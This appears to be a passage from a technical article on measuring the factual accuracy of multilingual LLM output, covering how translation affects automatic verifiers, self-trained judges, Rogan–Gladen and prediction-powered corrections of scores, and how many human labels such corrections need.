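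Google Translate probably distorted some of the Bengali claims. When GPT-4 judged claims from its own Bengali biographies without Wikipedia text, it accepted 93.7% of the originals but only 82.9% of the translations, although annotators found support on the internet for 97.5% of the claims. Gemini Pro's acceptance rate fell from 86.2% to 73.6% in the same test. Neither model was given passages that could have been mistranslated, so the wording of the translated claims probably caused the drop.

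Alfano and colleagues tested four small open models as judges on MEMERAG, both in the original language and in English translation. Translation raised balanced accuracy in Hindi for all four, by 0.7 to 4.1 points. In German, Spanish and French, it lowered balanced accuracy in nine of 12 cases, by up to 5.4 points. Chance could explain any one of the Hindi gains, but the pattern fits the Bengali results. Translation helps when the verifier performs poorly in the language and the translator performs well. In many low-resource languages, both may perform poorly.

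### Training a judge without human labels

Alfano and colleagues trained their own judges without paying for labels. Their method, STEMF, starts with how-to articles from wikiHow and repeats three steps, using 1,000 articles each time.

1. A helper model summarises an article, which produces sentences that should be faithful to it. The helper also rewrites the article so that every sentence contradicts the original, and then summarises the rewritten version. The sentences in this second summary should be unfaithful to the original.
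2. The judge reads the original article with one of these sentences, gives a verdict and explains it. If the verdict matches the expected label, the explanation and verdict go into the training data. If it doesn't, the judge gets up to two more attempts.
3. The researchers fine-tune the judge on the verdicts they kept.

For example, the rewritten version of the page on Rahima Sarkar might describe a painter from Dhaka. The sentence "She is a painter from Dhaka" would then be unfaithful, and the judge would learn only from attempts in which it rejected that sentence. In the best-performing setup, the helper was the judge's own starting model, so the judge learned entirely from data it had produced.

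The table shows balanced accuracy before and after training on English articles alone.

| Test language | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after | Gemma 2 9B before | Gemma 2 9B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (MEMERAG) | 69.6 | 77.8 | 76.3 | 78.4 |
| French (MEMERAG) | 63.5 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 74.3 |
| German (MEMERAG) | 57.9 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 70.6 |
| Spanish (MEMERAG) | 61.6 | 77.7 | 73.8 | 77.0 |
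| Hindi (MEMERAG) | 57.5 | 81.3 | 69.1 | 81.4 |
| Arabic (mFACE) | 64.2 | 72.7 | 72.8 | 72.0 |
| Italian (translated FRANK) | 68.4 | 82.6 | 81.5 | 85.0 |

Scores rose most in Hindi for both small judges, by 24 and 12 points, and both gains are too large to attribute to chance. After training, both did better in Hindi than in English, and better in Hindi than the untrained Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 76.7. The training articles were in English and can't have taught them Hindi, so they must already have read it fairly well. They probably learned how to do the task, for example by checking each detail against the document before giving a verdict. A model with low accuracy in a language may therefore still understand it.

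These were the best of many trained versions, and Alfano and colleagues seem to have picked them using the same benchmarks, so the figures may be a little optimistic. They trained each model two more times to check that the results could be reproduced.

English was also the best training language overall. Training on English raised balanced accuracy by an average of 7.8 points across five starting models and all the tests, compared with 6.2 for a mix of all seven languages and 4.4 for Hindi alone. The difference between training on one language and training on a mix wasn't statistically significant.

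Including the test language in the training data seems to help a judge only if the starting model already performs well in that language. Alfano and colleagues measured the starting model's performance with MMMLU, a general-knowledge exam that people translated into many languages. Training on the test language was weakly correlated with higher balanced accuracy (0.20) where the starting model scored above 65% on the exam in that language, and with lower balanced accuracy (−0.21) where it scored below 65%.

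A likely reason is that the model has to write its own training examples. Alfano and colleagues also tried having Qwen2.5-7B insert errors directly into its summaries, which was difficult for the model. Training on the resulting examples in all seven languages improved balanced accuracy by only 3.9 points, compared with 10.0 when the model rewrote whole articles. With English articles alone, the gains were much closer, at 10.2 points for inserting errors and 12.3 for rewriting articles.

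Replacing half of the synthetic examples with human-labelled news summaries from FRANK, most of them machine-translated, reduced the gain from 10.0 points to 8.0. The FRANK labels came from a different kind of text, so native labels might still help.

None of the languages tested is low-resource by Joshi's classification, and the judges checked whole sentences. Alfano and colleagues also don't give separate acceptance rates for supported and unsupported sentences, so we can't tell whether the trained judges' scores would be too high or too low, or whether the error would be the same in Hindi as in English.

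### Correcting the average score

A correction leaves the judge as it is and adjusts the score. If a is the automatic score, p is the true score, and s and u are the shares of supported and unsupported claims that the verifier accepts, we can rearrange the score formula as:

a = u + p × (s − u)

Subtracting u and dividing by s − u gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

p = (a − u) / (s − u)

People have to label a sample of claims, called a calibration set, to estimate s and u. In the audit by Vu and colleagues, Gemini Pro, using Wikipedia passages, accepted 43.8% of the claims in its own Bengali biographies. It accepted 52.7% of the claims that annotators could confirm on the internet and 3.3% of the others. The corrected score is (43.8 − 3.3) / (52.7 − 3.3), or 82%, the same as the human score.

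This match is guaranteed because the rates come from the same claims as the score, so testing the correction requires applying the rates to other text. The next table shows other scores Gemini Pro gave, corrected with its rates from the biographies it wrote itself and capped at 100%.

| Biographies | Raw score | Corrected with rates from the same language | Corrected with Spanish rates | Human score |
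|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's, Arabic | 56 | – | 70 | 69 |
| Gemini's, Bengali | 44 | – | 48 | 82 |
| GPT-4's, Spanish | 73 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| GPT-4's, Arabic | 74 | 98 | 100 | 92 |
| GPT-4's, Bengali | 53 | 100 | 64 | 98 |

Correcting the scores with rates from the same language worked reasonably well for a different writer, leaving errors of 2 to 6 points where the raw scores had been 18 to 45 points too low. Spanish rates also worked in Arabic, but in Bengali they left the score 34 points too low in both cases. Gemini Pro rejected far more true Bengali claims than the Spanish rates predict. A researcher could not have detected this problem from the raw Bengali scores.

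The correction adjusts the score toward whatever the human labels measure. Here the labels recorded whether claims were true according to the internet, so the correction made up for missing pages as well as the verifier's mistakes. Labels based on one Wikipedia page would have corrected the same Bengali score to about 58%. Either way, the correction fixes only the average and doesn't identify which claims are false.

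The formula also becomes unreliable when s and u are close. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) requires the judge to do better than random guessing. If s is 55% and u is 50%, the formula divides by 0.05, so a one-point error in the raw score becomes a 20-point error in the corrected score. If the rates are equal, the formula divides by zero and gives no result.

Fiedler's tests on multiple-choice questions show both problems in practice. On biology questions, s − u (Youden's J) was only 0.09 for Mistral Large's verdicts on one model's answers, with an uncertainty range that included zero, and 0.38 for its verdicts on a second model's answers. When Fiedler used a single set of rates to correct both models' scores on these questions, the correction confidently put the wrong model ahead. In simulations with a weak judge and a large difference in J, the shared correction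 was worse than no correction.

So even within one language, rates from one writer's text may not apply to another's. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and how much J differs between models. Making the same comparison between two languages requires labels in both.

### A correction for 30 languages

Ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš corrected their estimates of hallucination rates in 30 languages, although they had human labels in only five. Their detector uses a Wikipedia article as a reference to mark which tokens of an answer are hallucinated. To build it, they machine-translated about 30,000 English training examples into all 30 languages and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on them. They then ran the detector on answers from 11 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

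Ul Islam and colleagues adjusted the number of flagged tokens with two measures of the detector's accuracy:

estimated rate = (precision × tokens flagged) / (recall × all tokens)

Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are really hallucinated, so multiplying the number of flagged tokens by it removes false alarms. Recall is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector flags, so dividing by it adds back the ones it missed. If the detector flags 100 of 1,000 tokens with 60% precision and 80% recall, the estimate is 100 × 0.6 = 60 correctly flagged tokens and 60 / 0.8 = 75 hallucinated tokens in total, or 7.5%.

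For most languages, precision and recall came from silver labels, which are made by a model instead of people. GPT-4 wrote an answer, inserted errors into it and marked where they were. In Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, native annotators also marked errors in the same texts, without seeing GPT-4's marks. The table compares the detector's F1 on the two kinds of label. The last column shows how much the paper's estimated hallucination rate changes when human labels replace silver ones.

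| Language | F1, silver labels | F1, human labels | Change in estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 82.5 | 61.6 | about 10% higher |
| Chinese | 69.7 | 58.7 | about 7% higher |
| German | 89.5 | 65.0 | about 25% lower |
| Russian | 89.1 | 65.5 | about 15% lower |
| Turkish | 86.4 | 72.5 | about 12% higher |

The detector did much better on silver labels, probably because GPT-4 had also made the errors in the detector's training data. Ul Islam and colleagues point out that the estimate depends only on the ratio of precision to recall, so the errors cancel out if both are too high by the same proportion. They compared the two sets of estimated rates for three models in the five languages, found a correlation of 0.83, and concluded that silver labels are good enough for the other 25 languages.

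That correlation is weaker support than it seems. Both sets of estimates start from the same counts of flagged tokens, and switching from silver to human labels multiplies all three models' rates in a language by roughly the same factor. The comparison therefore has only five independent factors, one for each language. They range from a reduction of a quarter to an increase of about an eighth, and differences of that size can reverse a ranking. For the model Aya, the hallucination rate is higher in German than in Turkish with the silver labels (11.5% and 10.6%) but lower with the human labels (8.7% and 11.9%).

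All five languages are also well resourced, according to Ul Islam and colleagues. The human labels may agree with GPT-4 more than typical annotators' labels would, because five people labelled the same 50 answers in each language and the researchers kept the labels of whoever agreed most with GPT-4.

Another weakness of the formula is that precision depends on how common hallucinations are. Suppose a detector flags 80% of hallucinated tokens and 5% of correct ones. If 30% of the tokens in the test answers are hallucinated, its precision is 87%. The table applies this 87% to answers with fewer hallucinations and compares the result with Rogan–Gladen, which uses the 80% and 5% directly.

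| True rate | Tokens flagged | Precision and recall correction | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.5% | 7.1% | 2% |
| 5% | 8.8% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 13.6% | 10% |
| 30% | 27.5% | 30% | 30% |

Two languages with true rates of 2% and 10% would appear to have rates of 7.1% and 13.6%, so a fivefold difference would look less than twofold. GPT-4 was used to insert errors into the test answers, so they probably contain more hallucinations than ordinary answers. The study may therefore make languages look more alike in their rates than they are.

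Ul Islam and colleagues' estimated hallucination rates ranged from 5.8% in Sindhi, which has about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, to 16.8% in Hebrew. Across the 30 languages, the rates didn't correlate with a language's share of Common Crawl or its number of Wikipedia articles. Models gave longer answers in languages they handled better, and those answers contained more hallucinated tokens in total but not a higher proportion of them.

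The finding could be correct, but it depends on the silver labels being about equally good in every language. If the detector misses more natural errors in Sindhi than in German, while still catching the ones GPT-4 inserts, Sindhi's low rate is partly an artefact. The choice of questions may also affect the rates. GPT-4 wrote them from articles of at least 2,000 characters in each language's own Wikipedia, so they cover only subjects that have fairly long articles there. The study gives no evidence of a link between hallucination rates and a language's resources, but without human labels in languages like Sindhi it can't rule one out.

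### How many native labels a correction needs

A corrected score is uncertain for two reasons. The verifier has scored a limited number of claims, n, and people have labelled a limited number. If the calibration set has m₁ supported and m₀ unsupported claims, the variance given by Lee and colleagues is, in our notation:

variance ≈ [ a(1 − a)/n + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × u(1 − u)/m₀ ] / (s − u)²

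Running a verifier costs little, so n can be large enough to make the first term negligible. Suppose we label 100 randomly chosen claims to correct Gemini Pro's Bengali score, and 82 turn out to be supported. With s = 0.527, u = 0.033 and p = 0.82, the second term is 0.00204 and the third is 0.00006. Dividing their sum by 0.494² gives 0.0086, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.093. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the corrected score is 82% with an interval from 64% to 100%. With 400 labels, the interval is 73% to 91%.

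Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for limited samples, which hardly change these results. In one of their examples, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, but the corrected score is 0%, so the half of the interval below zero is cut off. With the same judge and number of labels, a text with a true score of 50% would have an interval about 18 points wide.

Labelling 100 Bengali claims by hand and ignoring Gemini Pro would give a score with a margin of error of 7.5 points, compared with 18 for the corrected score. The correction adds so much noise because Gemini Pro labels barely half of the true claims as true.

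An alternative called prediction-powered inference, or PPI, starts from the human labels and uses the verifier only to adjust them:

estimate = human score on the labelled claims + λ × (verifier's score on all claims − verifier's score on the labelled claims)

The weight λ is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the verifier is more accurate. A useless verifier gets a weight near zero, so it barely changes the estimate. Suppose people judge 84 of the 100 labelled Bengali claims to be supported, and Gemini Pro accepts 47% of those 100 claims but 44% of the whole collection. The sample probably has slightly too many supported claims, so with λ = 0.3 the estimate drops by 0.3 × 3 points, from 84% to 83.1%.

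The table gives the margins of error for several verifiers, assuming a true score of 82%, a random sample of independent claims and a very large number of automatically scored claims. Each pair of numbers gives the share of supported claims the verifier accepts, followed by the share of unsupported claims it accepts.

| Verifier | Rogan–Gladen, 100 labels | Rogan–Gladen, 400 labels | PPI, 100 labels | PPI, 400 labels |
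|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 5% | ±4.7 | ±2.4 | ±4.0 | ±2.0 |
| 90% and 10% | ±7.4 | ±3.7 | ±5.3 | ±2.6 |
| 53% and 3% (Gemini Pro, Bengali) | ±18.2 | ±9.1 | ±7.0 | ±3.5 |
| 70% and 50% | ±45.7 | ±22.8 | ±7.4 | ±3.7 |
| Human labels only | ±7.5 | ±3.8 | ±7.5 | ±3.8 |

PPI is at least as precise as human labels alone in every row, while Rogan–Gladen is much worse with the two weakest verifiers. PPI also stayed reliable in Fiedler's simulations as the judge got worse. However, Rogan–Gladen's labels can be used for more than one text. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased when the new text is more or less accurate than the labelled one, provided that s and u don't change, whereas PPI can become biased. A team that scores ten models in Bengali might therefore label claims from two of them, check that s and u match, and apply those rates to the other eight. With PPI, the team would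 need labels for all ten.

A better judge reduces the number of labels needed. Training raised s − u, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, from 0.15 to 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B in Hindi. Because the Rogan–Gladen correction divides by this difference, the margin of error would shrink to roughly a quarter.

Comparing two languages takes more labels than scoring one, because both scores are uncertain. With 400 labels each in Spanish and Bengali, the margin of error on the gap between Gemini Pro's corrected scores would be about 12 points with Rogan–Gladen and 5 with PPI. Both margins are small enough to show that the 20-point lead for Spanish in the raw scores was wrong, but too large to reliably detect a true gap of 3 points.

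Very small samples are risky with any method. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a software package that does not report corrected statistics with fewer than 15 labelled items, and cites evidence that PPI can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few labels. Fifteen Bengali claims would leave a margin of error of about 19 points without a verifier, so 15 should be treated as a minimum rather than a recommended sample size.

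These calculations also assume that each claim is independent evidence, which isn't true of claims from the same biography. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in a study of reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 labelled 65,704 pairs as similar or not, and the researchers applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to the results, using 164 pairs with known labels. They calculated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole papers instead of single pairs. They acknowledge assuming that GPT-5.4's error rates were the same for all the pairs.

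How the labelled claims are spread across biographies can matter as much as their number. Gemini Pro's Bengali biographies contain about 59 claims each, so 400 labelled claims could come from only seven biographies. If the labels within a biography are correlated at 0.1, those 400 claims give about as much information as 59 independent ones. Labelling five claims from each of 80 biographies would raise that to about 286, but the annotators would have to read many more Wikipedia pages.
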